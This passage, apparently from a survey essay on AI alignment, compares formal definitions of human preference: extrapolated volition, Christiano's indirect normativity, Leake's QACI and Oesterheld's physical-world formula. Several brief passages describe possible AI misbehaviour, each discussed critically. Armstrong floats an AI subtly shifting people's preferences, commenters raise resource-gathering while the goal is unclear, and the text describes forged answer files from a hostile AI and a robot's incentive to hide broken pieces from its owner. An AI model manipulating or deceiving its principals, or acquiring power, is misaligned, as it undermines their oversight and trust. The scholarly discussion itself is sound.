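The commenter asked for whom desires explain Martin's behavior better. A being that could track every particle in Martin's brain would predict his next cigarette without needing the word "desire", so the commenter would tell such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a desire. Ku could answer that being able to predict a gas molecule by molecule doesn't make its temperature unreal. Her difficulty is that she asks for the algorithm that best satisfies several conditions at once, so someone has to decide how to weigh compression against charity. Different weightings could yield different desires for the same brain. Scientists face a similar trade-off between simplicity and fit when they compare theories, but they can usually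 wait for an experiment that separates the candidates. If two descriptions of Martin agree on everything he does and on every event in his brain, no experiment could distinguish them.

Ku and Armstrong differ less in practice than in philosophy. Both of their definitions depend on numbers that a designer has to choose, and both are safer the less those numbers matter. If the robot would help Martin quit under every reasonable setting, nobody would need to settle whether it had discovered his preference or constructed it. The adjustment of a third in his example suggests that reasonable settings will sometimes lead to different results.

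Armstrong also expects that when an AI announces "this is what you really prefer", almost everyone will be inclined to say no, partly because a machine said it. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function so that they accept it. If designers were confident the function was safe, he adds, they might want the AI to shift people's preferences subtly towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less and resist it more, and proposed letting them change the function whenever they thought they wanted something else.

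## Preference as what a person would want on reflection

Idealised preference is what a being would prefer with more knowledge, time or consistency than it has. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, introduces the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. Most people would bring her the lemonade. They work out what she would ask for if she had seen inside the refrigerator, and act on that instead of on what she said.

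A definition based on choices or feelings starts from the person as she is and needs a separate rule for her mistakes. Idealisation leaves the mistakes to her. Ku's program already does some of this by applying a person's own higher-order standards. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form, in which the utility of a possible world $w$ is

$$U(w) = \text{how good she would judge } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection}.$$

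Yudkowsky's version improves the person in three ways. She knows more facts, as in the lemonade case. She can consider more arguments, so someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. She also understands herself better. Arbital's example is a campaigner who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. He would stop if he saw a printout of his emotions that showed his bitterness towards people who wear them.

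A person who understands themselves better may also gain more self-control, and then someone has to decide which part of the person should control the others. With perfect self-control, Martin would stop smoking. But if designers give control to the part of him that wants to quit, they have decided against the craving before he starts to reflect.

On this account, people can be wrong about their own preferences. Arbital compares this with counting apples. Someone can miscount the apples on a table, and a pill that changes her count doesn't change how many there are. In the same way, a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right, because the extrapolation starts from the mind she has now. (Fixing the starting point like this has costs if her values later change for good reasons.)

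Similar theories existed in philosophy long before anyone applied them to AI. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Peter Railton, for example, explained what is good for a person in terms of what a better-informed version of that person would want. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI.

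### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI it proposes would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

Faster thought lets people finish arguments that would otherwise take them several lifetimes. Growing up together matters because people change each other's minds by arguing, and their views might diverge if they each reflected alone. The AI therefore has to predict how people would develop as a group.

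Arbital argues against simply using the values people hold today. If the ancient Greeks had instructed a superintelligence, they would have asked it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. They could have avoided this by noticing that people sometimes change their minds and asking the machine to work out how their own views would change. Someone sure of liberal democratic values is in a similar position if she would want to adjust her definition of them after further discussion.

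To see how the agreement rule works, suppose humanity consists of Ruth, Martin and one other neighbour. Ruth wants to fell the chestnut tree in their street because she thinks it is diseased, and the other two want to keep it. The tree is healthy, and all three would want to keep it if they knew that, so the AI protects it. They also disagree about whether the church bells should ring at seven in the morning. If they would still disagree however much they learned and talked it over, the AI leaves the bells alone.

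Yudkowsky described this goal in English, but not precisely enough for anyone to program it. A programmer would need to know exactly what knowledge "knew more" adds to a mind, in what order the mind learns it, and how much agreement is enough.

### Christiano's person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. In his forum post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with this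 goal, but that a precise goal lets people make precise objections.

If Ruth were the person chosen, the definition would work as follows.

1. Scientists record her brain activity. The definition specifies a search through possible models for one that explains the recordings, and the result, $H$, is a mathematical description of Ruth.
2. The definition specifies an idealised computer, $T$, with unlimited time and memory. This part is easy to write down, since a standard mathematical model of a computer or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do.
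3. The definition connects the two, so that the hypothetical Ruth can type programs into the computer and read the results. She can think for centuries, make herself comfortable surroundings, and create a community to work with.
4. When she has finished, the process outputs a number, $U$. The AI's goal is to make $U$ as high as possible.

A hypothetical calculation can depend on what a real AI does. The hypothetical Ruth might write a program that simulates many worlds, finds the AI in one of them, and outputs 0.9 if the AI treats people well and 0.1 if it doesn't. The AI could then raise $U$ by treating people well, even though Ruth would never meet it.

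Nobody has to run the process that defines $U$. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. Christiano argued that an AI could still have well-founded beliefs about $U$. For example, people can predict that Ruth would not reward torture, and an AI that reasons as well as they do could too.

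One commenter doubted that the AI could always follow people's reasoning. Suppose that designers replaced the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data, though no practical computer could recover them from it. The definition could specify a search for the data, so it would still pick out the same Ruth. People could still say that she would oppose torture, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition alone. The reply was that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter answered that it would first need a usable model of a human, and that people couldn't answer its questions while nobody knew how to formalise a word like "torture". An AI that starts with little computing power might therefore have no idea for some time what its goal requires. Other commenters worried that it might gather resources in the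 meantime, which is useful for almost any goal and could destroy a great deal.

Step 1 could also fail if designers follow the natural rule of choosing the shortest program that reproduces the recordings. Christiano (2011) had pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best description of a human's behaviour may consist mostly of the description of the universe. Such a program might reproduce Ruth's recordings perfectly without isolating anything that designers could connect to a computer.

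*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about the model are also decisions about ethics. The author is less generous when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. But people's sympathy for others may depend on having been hungry themselves, so perhaps the model should experience hunger but make decisions only when it is well fed. Each choice could affect what Ruth concludes after several centuries.

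### Leake's question-and-answer interval

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment group Orthogonal, avoids modelling a brain directly in her plan, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). She uses mathematics to refer to a particular file on a particular computer and to what a person would have done if the file had been different.

In Ruth's case, the procedure begins when her computer generates several gigabytes of random data and she looks at it immediately. It is noise, so she goes on with her week. But she has resolved that if she ever finds a readable question in the data, she will spend about a week on it and save her answer in a second file, with a long code that marks it as an answer. In reality she never finds a question, but the AI's goal depends on what she would have written if she had found one.

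To refer to this mathematically, the definition starts with all the universes that a computer program could produce. It searches them for Ruth's file, which is so large and random that it is unlikely to exist anywhere else. Each program that finds the file must be paired with another that replaces the file and changes nothing else in the world. Shorter, faster programs get more weight. The definition then replaces the random file with a question, such as a request for a good scoring function over actions, runs the altered world forward, and takes the first marked answer to appear.

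The answer is a function that gives a score to every action the AI could take. In simplified form, the total score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{h} P(h)\, S_h(a),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about which universe is real and where Ruth's files are in it, $P(h)$ is its weight, and $S_h$ is the function that she would return if $h$ were true. The AI outputs the action with the highest score and stops. Leake expects that action to build a better AI.

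A week is too short to work through all of moral philosophy, but Ruth's answer can include a new question to herself, along with her notes. Another Ruth then starts on the same Monday, knowing nothing of the previous week except what is in the file. She can repeat this for as many weeks as she likes, or have many Ruths work on the same problem and compare results. If she includes a mathematical expression in her next question, the next Ruth will receive its value, however long it would take to calculate.

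The AI can't flatter or threaten Ruth into a convenient answer, because the week comes before anyone switches the AI on, and the first question is fixed. This is an advantage over an AI that asks its owner what she wants. However, the designers must confine the AI so strictly that its chosen action is its only influence on the world. A commenter thought such an AI would have to be far more intelligent than people before it could do anything useful, and preferred a design that designers could make more capable step by step.

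| | Christiano | Leake |
|---|---|---|
| How the definition finds the person | A model fitted to recordings of her brain | A unique file on her computer |
| Where she thinks | With an unlimited computer, for as long as she likes | In an altered copy of the real world, about a week at a time |
| What designers must also specify | How to choose among models, and how the person and computer communicate | Which universes to consider, how to find and replace the file, how to recognise an answer, and the first question |
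| What the process returns | A number for the AI to raise | A score for each action |
| What the person has to decide | What is good, whom to consult and when to stop | The same |

The search for the file may sometimes find files in random places, but Leake hopes that their meaningless scores will have little effect on the average. Deliberate forgery is more dangerous, because a hostile AI, on Earth or elsewhere, could fill its surroundings with files that look like Ruth's answers. Suppose Ruth scores a good action 0.9 and a slightly worse one 0.8, while the forged answers score them 0 and 1. If forgeries have a tenth of the weight, the good action gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 and the worse one gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so the worse action scores higher.

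Leake suggests several defences, including preferring the earliest answers, identifying our world by a large body of data such as a copy of Wikipedia, and combining the scores by a bargaining rule that resists threats, but the plan still lists the problem as open. Leake also admits having no serious training in mathematics before starting this work and asks others to look for mistakes.

### When the order of reflection matters

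Suppose one hypothetical Ruth starts by reading a philosopher who argues that only pleasant experiences matter. She comes to see her attachment to the letters as a confusion and never reads the novels that might have changed her mind. Another Ruth starts with the novels, decides that keeping faith with the dead is among the most important things in life, and finds the philosopher shallow. Both had access to the same facts and as much time as they wanted, so either one's view could count as "what Ruth would want on reflection."

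For many choices the order won't matter. Someone torn between the city and the country who tried both for long enough would often end up with the same favourite, whichever they tried first. Cases are harder when an early conclusion changes what a person later pays attention to. One commenter thought Christiano's proposal could behave chaotically because the person has to create her own surroundings, and her first decisions about them affect every later one. Christiano agreed that her values could change in several ways. For instance, someone who finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer will realise that she is hypothetical, and may start to care more about hypothetical people.

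Social surroundings could influence what a person wants on reflection as much as arguments do. A commenter under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on the competition for status around them, and that this competition can even make people want to protect their views from further reflection. If Ruth fills her hypothetical world with people who admire her, she may never reconsider anything they admire.

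*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the more hopeful possibility that the true utility function is so clearly better than the alternatives that anyone who had settled on a worse one would eventually notice it and switch. But the author doubts that this is certain enough to stake the future on. If reflection stops at a function that only resembles the right one, the result could be as bad as using an incomplete list of values.

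Designers could average over many possible paths, as Ku does, or follow Yudkowsky and have the AI act only where the paths agree. Requiring agreement is safer and would at least prevent the AI from destroying the letters if some of the Ruths treasured them, but it may leave the AI with little to do. Either way, designers would have to choose which paths to include, and how to weight them or how many must agree.

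### When the idealised person is a stranger

The philosopher David Sobel argued against theories of this kind in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives fairly, he argued, the idealised person must know what it is like to live each one. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing any other way of life, and nobody can have that experience while remembering other lives. If she lives each life in turn and forgets it before the next, she never has all of them in mind at once, and her final judgement may depend on which memories return and in what order.

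Sobel also worried that an idealised Ruth, who had experienced and understood every kind of life, might see the actual Ruth's life as most people see life after severe brain damage. She might even conclude that the actual Ruth would be better off dead, and the actual Ruth has no obvious reason to accept this as her own preference.

Railton's version of the theory helps with the second argument. It is based on what the idealised person would want her actual self to want, given her actual abilities and circumstances, rather than on what the idealised person would want for herself. An idealised Ruth who finds detective stories childish could still want the real Ruth to have plenty of them. But this works only if the idealised Ruth still cares about the real one, and reflection might change that too.

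One of Christiano's commenters raised a related problem with self-interest. If Ruth mostly wants good things for herself, her hypothetical copy may want good things for the copy. It could then direct the AI to benefit simulated people instead of the real Ruth. The definition would capture her selfish preference correctly but apply it to the wrong person.

Designers can reduce all these problems by idealising less. The friend who wanted juice needs only one more fact, and she is clearly still the same person once she has it. After a week of thought, as in QACI, Ruth is much more like her present self than she would be after a thousand years with an infinite computer. But a week will correct fewer of her mistakes, and a long chain of weeks could still produce conclusions she would find incomprehensible today. Neither proposal specifies how much idealisation is too much, so the hypothetical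 person has to decide when to stop, and she may no longer be a good judge of it.

### When nobody can correct the deliberation

If an adviser starts giving strange advice, friends notice and clients leave. The hypothetical Ruth has no friends or clients unless she creates them. She might use the computer to make herself blissfully happy and put off the task for ever. A commenter compared her to someone kidnapped and locked in a box to answer a moral question, who might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she could quickly make her surroundings very pleasant and bring in colleagues. Another commenter thought that one person could not organise a whole society while also preventing her own values from drifting.

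Small risks add up over a long time. If each simulated year carried a 0.1 per cent chance that Ruth's values changed irreversibly for the worse, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without such a change would be about 37 per cent. The 0.1 per cent rate is made up for illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

Leake's many separate weeks guard better against accidents. Suppose that a lorry or an illness spoils 1 per cent of them, independently. If three Ruths work on the same question and a fourth accepts the majority answer, two or more of the three will fail only about 0.03 per cent of the time. However, they all have the same brain and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and persuasive mistakes may spread through their notes. Leake also lists as an unsolved problem the possibility that somebody launches a dangerous AI during the hypothetical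 week.

The AI could report what it expects the deliberation to conclude, and real people could refuse to go ahead if the report horrified them. But idealisation is meant to correct people's present judgement, so they might refuse a good conclusion because they had not yet heard the arguments for it. They might also accept a bad one that sounded reasonable. A veto would probably catch the worst failures, such as a hypothetical Ruth who had gone mad, but would help much less against subtle ones.

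### A trusted process in place of a definition

Ruth's preference must be something the process is supposed to find, not whatever the process returns. Otherwise the process could never get her preference wrong, yet everyone who discusses these proposals, including Christiano and Leake, describes ways in which it could. If a lorry hit Ruth on the Tuesday of her hypothetical week, or she went mad from loneliness, the process could return the wrong answer, but her real preferences wouldn't change.

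The two formal proposals therefore define a process that people have reason to trust, instead of defining preference itself. Neither requires a ranking of outcomes. QACI scores actions, and Leake remarks that utility functions need not be involved at all. Christiano's hypothetical person could use her number to make the AI rebuild itself as something quite different.

Extrapolated volition is closer to a real definition. As Arbital describes it, the extrapolation counts only arguments that meet the person's own standards for a valid argument. It would ignore a pattern of rotating spirals that changed her mind by disrupting her brain, even if the pattern worked reliably. But nobody has written this version as mathematics. Doing so would require a way to find those standards in her mind, which Ku tried to supply.

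Delegating the problem has practical advantages. Christiano wanted researchers to concentrate on avoiding a possible catastrophe and leave as much philosophy as possible to someone with more time. A commenter who compared his proposal with Ku's liked that Christiano's assumes less about the nature of morality. If Ruth concludes that preferences are computations in the brain, or that they are feelings, she can use that theory, whereas designers who build in a theory have to be right from the start. Another commenter considered the approach superficial, because real people could work on the problem now instead of handing it to imaginary people with imaginary computers. Designers do have to do some of that work themselves, since they must understand enough about good reasoning to choose Ruth and to know what could mislead her.

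The process also needs a person capable of carrying it out. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* pointed out that a village fool would fail, and wondered how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Ruth's cat may prefer the warm chair to the cold one, but it can't carry out the process because it can't read a question or write a scoring function. Its preference therefore affects the AI only if a hypothetical human decides that it should.

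## The preferences of every creature in a physical world

The fourth kind of definition starts from physics and doesn't require a being to reason about what it wants, so it can cover Ruth's cat. The cat only has to be an object that someone with a certain goal might have chosen to make. In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) turned this idea into a formula that applies to every object in a world.

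Preference utilitarianism is the moral view that people should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected as far as possible. Economists such as Harsanyi have written it as a sum of utilities, but their models start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. A physical description of the world contains no such list. A person's brain obeys the same laws as a kitchen table, so a complete theory has to work out which objects have preferences as well as what those preferences are.

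### A world made of cells

Oesterheld uses cellular automata as simple model worlds. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, each in one of a few states, such as black or white, with a rule that determines the world's next state from its present one. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a few simple rules produce shapes that travel, collide and build other shapes, but nothing in the grid marks any of them as an agent.

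A structure $s$ is any finite set of cells at one moment, together with their states. A history $h$ is the full sequence of states the world passes through, and a utility function $u$ assigns a number to each history.

To decide what a structure wants, Oesterheld considers how people might study a very odd organism. They could put it in different surroundings and see what it brings about. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, raising that quantity may be its goal. But entropy, a measure of disorder, rises almost everywhere, so its rise would not be evidence of a goal. People should also be suspicious of a very complicated goal that exactly fits the organism's behavior.

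Bayes' theorem takes account of all these considerations. Oesterheld treats "$s$ has the goal $u$" as equivalent to "someone whose goal was $u$ chose $s$", and calculates

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

$P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise $u$ would have put $s$ in that place at that time. The prior, $P(u)$, is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior based on description length, under which each extra bit roughly halves a goal's probability. Dividing by $P(s)$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

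The chooser is imaginary. Oesterheld accepts that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions", only the structure itself.

### One pattern and two possible goals

Suppose a structure consists of three cells in a row, coloured black, white, black, which is one of eight possible colourings. Another cell nearby serves as a lamp, and this pattern usually turns it on. One candidate goal, $u_L$, gives 1 to a history in which the lamp comes on and 0 to any other. The other, $u_0$, gives 0 to every history, so a structure with this goal has no preference between histories. If $u_0$ is two bits shorter to describe, the priors are 0.8 for $u_0$ and 0.2 for $u_L$.

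Suppose no other pattern turns the lamp on. A chooser who wanted it on might then pick this pattern with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven with probability 0.05. A chooser who didn't care would pick each pattern with probability 0.125. The probability that the pattern wants the lamp on is therefore

$$P(u_L \mid s) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.2}{0.65 \times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.8} \approx 0.57.$$

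If four of the eight patterns turned the lamp on, the chooser might pick each of those four with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The result would then fall to about 0.29, because turning the lamp on is weak evidence of a goal when half of all patterns do it.

The prior matters at least as much as the pattern's behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes weighting all utility functions equally or favouring those with short descriptions. Equal weights would raise the first result from 57 to 84 per cent.

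| Prior probability of $u_L$ | Result if only this pattern lights the lamp | Result if half of the patterns do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 62% |

The welfare of a structure is the average of the candidate utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

$$W_s(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,u(h).$$

With the original priors, the pattern's welfare is 0.57 if the lamp comes on and 0 if it doesn't. To evaluate a whole history, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step $t$:

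$$W(h) = \sum_t \sum_{s \text{ at } t} \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,u(h).$$

If a second pattern prefers the lamp off with probability 0.9, and no other structure has a preference about the lamp, then the history with the lamp off scores 0.9 and the one with it on scores 0.57, so the lamp should stay off.

The sum resembles Dewey's formula for a value learner, but the probabilities in Dewey's formula represent the agent's uncertainty about which utility function is correct. In Oesterheld's sum, no utility function is the correct one, so the weighted average is the structure's actual welfare.

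Nobody can calculate the total, even for a simulated world. It includes a term for every possible utility function, and it may grow without limit or depend on the order of addition. Oesterheld suggests subtracting one history's terms from another's before adding, which would still allow many comparisons between histories. Calculating the total for the real world would also require translating the definition into physics and knowing the state of every particle. The term $P(s \mid u)$ also requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which is right.

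### From a rock to a copied person

A rock in Ruth's garden is no better suited to most goals than any other lump of matter, so nearly all its probability should go to indifferent utility functions. It is perfectly suited to the goal of this exact rock lying in this exact place, but that goal takes a long description and so has a tiny prior. This definition improves on defining preference by behaviour alone, which gives preferences even to a falling stone. niplav (2023), a blogger critical of preference utilitarianism, adds that under a purely behavioural definition, a system at rest would seem to have satisfied its preferences.

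By contrast, the formula probably gives Ruth's thermostat a definite preference, because few arrangements of matter would keep her kitchen at 22.5 degrees and the goal can be described briefly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is more cautious because it adds a rival explanation, that the system is a device that merely responds to its inputs. A thermostat is then a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

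One experiment tested whether an object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons was better described as an agent or a device. An agent would be heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with mistakes, while a device would choose each move based only on its last move and what was in front of it. When the object went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by nearly 1,000 to 1. It still favoured an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

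An ant could be either a device or a creature with preferences, depending on how it behaves. If it only follows a scent trail, it resembles the object that turned at walls. If it finds new routes to food when someone blocks the old one, its behavior is better explained by saying that it wants food. Oesterheld's formula has no separate category for devices, so even an ant that only follows a trail may count as wanting whatever the trail leads to.

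Adding that category works less well with a prior based only on length. A program for a device can include a general-purpose simulator of agents, so describing an agent as a device never takes many more bits than describing it as an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about irrational people depends on a similar trick. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, which increases the penalty on explanations that use this trick.

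For a person, the prior favours simple goals over the detailed values that the strategy was meant to capture. In the invented numbers used earlier, a full statement of Ruth's values takes 10,000,000 bits. A cruder goal, such as staying warm, fed and in company, might take 1,000. The full statement can score higher overall only if it makes her exact brain enormously more probable than the crude goal does. This is possible because her brain contains much detail that would be pointless if she wanted only warmth, food and company.

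The goal of leaving many descendants is harder to exclude. It is short to state, and a chooser with that goal might well have picked a body and brain like Ruth's. Tomasik (2013), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, remarks that humans are, biologically, factories for producing evolutionary fitness. By equating a being's goal with the purpose someone might have had in choosing its body and brain, Oesterheld risks attributing to Ruth a preference that she would reject, as people who use contraception do.

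Suppose a machine builds an exact copy of Ruth in the next room. The copy occupies different cells, so the formula counts Ruth and the copy separately. If both women want the letters to stay on the table, that wish counts twice. Each may also want to be warm herself, and these are two different wishes.

For a similar reason, the formula includes the time at which a structure exists. Without it, two identical structures in the same place at different times would have to share one utility function over the whole of history, so neither could care about itself in particular. Including the time also means that Ruth counts again at every moment of her life. Tomasik accepts a similar conclusion, as he would give astronomically more weight to satisfying a being that holds one preference for a billion years than to satisfying a being that lasts a millisecond. He admits that this could make helping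 the old matter more than helping the young, if the old have held their preferences for longer.

### Can simple systems swamp the sum?

Oesterheld warned that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and that this is hard to check because the formula is incomputable. But some parts of the problem can be seen without computing the whole sum.

The formula counts every finite set of cells as a structure. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, gives the example of a system made up of his body and a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead. If the air is equally likely to be in its present state whatever Ruth wants, the probability of that state cancels out of Bayes' theorem, so Ruth and the air together have the same probable goals as Ruth alone. With 20 cells of air around her, there are $2^{20}$,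 or about a million, ways to include some, all or none of them, and the formula counts each resulting set as a separate Ruth.

This repetition could favour the thermostat over Ruth. In a finite world, if the thermostat needs 100 cells and Ruth needs 1,000, the thermostat belongs to $2^{900}$ times as many sets of cells as she does. If the other cells made no difference to the goals, the thermostat would dominate. The real comparison is less clear, because some sets contain both Ruth and the thermostat, and parts of Ruth may also count as agents.

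Tomasik considers counting only the smallest part of the world that does what a mind of a given kind does, which would exclude the air. But someone would have to specify what each kind of mind does. Another response is to accept the extra minds. *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024) argues that trillions of overlapping minds within one human being would not be especially absurd. Even if that is right, a decision still depends on how much each mind counts.

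Large numbers of creatures are a problem even without overlaps. The probabilities for each structure add up to 1, so if utilities run from 0 to 1, Ruth at one moment can count for at most 1, and a thermostat or an ant might count for nearly as much. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) discusses a similar result, that utilitarians who count welfare may have to favour large populations of small animals over small populations of large ones. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) considers the possibility that the combined interests of insects, or of future AI systems, outweigh those of humans.

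Most people would give simpler beings less weight. Tomasik would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds, and suggests that an animal's extra complexity may add moral weight. But the blogger jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, objects that needless complexity doesn't make a machine matter more. Anyone who thinks a thermostat doesn't count has to say which property it lacks and why that property matters.

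An AI that maximised the sum might also create satisfied preferences, for example by turning rocks into thermostats, each set to the temperature it already had. In the lamp example, a structure that doesn't care contributes 0, so each new thermostat would add to the total. If not caring contributed 1, the AI would have a reason to turn unhappy people into rocks. The constant assigned to not caring therefore matters whenever an action can turn a structure that doesn't care into one that does, or the reverse, although Oesterheld calls constant utility functions irrelevant to decisions. One alternative Tomasik describes is to pursue what beings want without counting the creation of satisfied preferences as a gain.

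### Comparing the strength of preferences

Oesterheld's sum, like Dewey's, needs a common scale for utilities. He says he doesn't solve this problem, but hopes that applying the same procedure to every structure makes the result morally acceptable.

The problem is worse if utilities have no size limit, because the prior penalizes large utilities too little. Multiplying a utility function by $10^{100}$ might add only 30 bits to its description, which reduces its prior by a factor of about a billion. The enlarged function would still contribute about $10^{91}$ times as much to the sum as the original. Oesterheld mentions restricting utilities to the interval from 0 to 1, which prevents this.

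Putting every creature's preferences on the same scale can give trivial preferences as much weight as serious ones. Tomasik imagines a being whose life can go in only two ways, with 62 cookies or with 63. If 0 is its worst possible life and 1 is its best, the extra cookie moves it from 0 to 1. Another being's life could be anywhere from prolonged torture, at 0, to a fulfilling life, at 1. Using the same scale for both gives one cookie as much weight as the difference between prolonged torture and a fulfilling life.

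Tomasik would rather weight preferences by intensity, but there is no agreed way to measure intensity across species. Willingness to pay would give the most weight to the rich, and bargaining power would give animals and future people no weight of their own. Brain capacity might serve as a rough guide, though he is unsure how much it should count. He notes that without any such weighting, plants and bacteria might dominate the calculation.

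### Satisfied preferences and believed satisfaction

Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), adapted the formula to a theory on which a being is well off when it believes that its preferences are satisfied. For an agent $a$ at time $t$, the new formula replaces the actual utility of the history with the utility that someone could expect from examining $a$'s physical state:

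$$H_a = \sum_u P(u \mid a \text{ at } t)\; \mathbb{E}[\,u(h) \mid a\,].$$

His example is Anna, who wants above all to protect the environment. Her memories of books, statistics and a visit to the Arctic suggest it is in a poor state, so the formula counts her as unhappy.

Under the original formula, breaking Ruth's vase lowers her welfare even if she never finds out, but under the new one, her welfare falls only if the accident leaves some trace in her. The robot therefore again has a reason to hide the pieces.

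A brain may also contain information its owner doesn't use well. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash next year, but believes his own chance is a hundred times lower, so he is happier than the formula implies. Oesterheld suggests that a better version of the formula might examine the algorithm the brain runs instead of every physical detail, which would bring the definition closer to Ku's.

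### Whose preferences count

A generic definition can return preferences for Ruth, her cat and the ants in her kitchen, but someone still has to decide whether to use all of them. Baum (2020) distinguishes three decisions facing designers of AI systems meant to follow society's views: whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A definition of preference addresses measurement.

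Oesterheld's definition also covers whose preferences count. It includes everything and uses the probabilities to reduce the influence of rocks, which avoids drawing a sharp line around life, consciousness or personhood, all of which are hard to define in physical terms. But designers could accept the rest of the formula, including every value of $P(u \mid s)$, and still add up the welfare of human beings alone.

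Suppose Ruth wants the robot to remove the ants, with a strength of 0.9, and removal would make each of the 500 ants worse off by 0.01. If the robot serves only Ruth, or serves all people and no neighbour objects, it removes the ants. If it serves all creatures, it leaves them, because their combined loss of 5 outweighs Ruth's gain. If each ant lost only 0.001, their combined loss would be 0.5, and the robot would remove them.

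Each group whose preferences a system might serve has drawbacks. A robot that serves one user may harm the neighbours. A definition might identify the system's creators by their place among its causes, but serving them gives the engineers power over everyone who uses the system. Serving all people leaves animals dependent on human sympathy. Tomasik gives the example of conservationists who value wilderness. Their wishes would carry almost no weight if the animals that predators eat alive counted equally, and he expects them to reject that way of deciding. A wider group may therefore seem fairer but be harder for powerful people to accept.

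Even "all people" is open to dispute, because it could include companies and states. Their goals may differ from those of every member, but counting them as well as their members might count some interests twice. Tomasik is inclined not to count them separately, though he isn't sure he would still think so after more reflection.

Including only beings that exist also gives people a reason to change who exists. If Martin could copy himself, his wishes would count for more. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people might try to influence such a system through fertility policy or even genocide. niplav describes a preference for as many instances of itself as possible to exist. A system that gave weight to each new instance could end up filling the universe with them.

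### Preferences about other people's lives

Once designers have chosen the preference-holders and a common scale, they could add up the utilities. Armstrong argues in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that this may give a majority too much power, because many people have preferences about other people's behavior and experiences.

Suppose ten neighbours each want Martin to go to church on Sundays, and each of their preferences has a strength of 1. Martin's preference for staying at home has a strength of 8. Adding up the preferences gives 10 to 8 in favour of church, even though Martin is the one who has to go.

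One of Armstrong's alternatives is to ignore preferences about other people. Martin could then stay at home, but the system would also ignore his neighbours' wish that nobody should beat or imprison him. It would ignore most preferences about social and cultural arrangements too, including the wish for everyone to have basic rights.

Armstrong's other alternative removes only preferences for other people to suffer. Someone could still want punishment as a deterrent or for the sake of a victim, but not for the sake of abstract justice. He thinks a majority might accept this compromise, since people often care more about their own lives than about controlling others. But this rule wouldn't help Martin if his neighbours sincerely wanted him in church for his own good.

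The boundary is also hard to define, as Armstrong admits, because wanting higher status for oneself is difficult to separate from wanting others to have less. If Ruth wants the best garden in the street, she could get her wish through improvements to her own garden or damage to her neighbours' gardens.

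## Finding and helping the agents that built the system

Oesterheld's formula finds preferences everywhere in a physical world, but someone else has to decide which of them to serve. Vanessa Kosoy's protocol also starts from physics, but it serves only the people who brought the system into existence. The system has to identify these people itself, so it looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing and selects its users from among them. It then infers what they want and acts for them.

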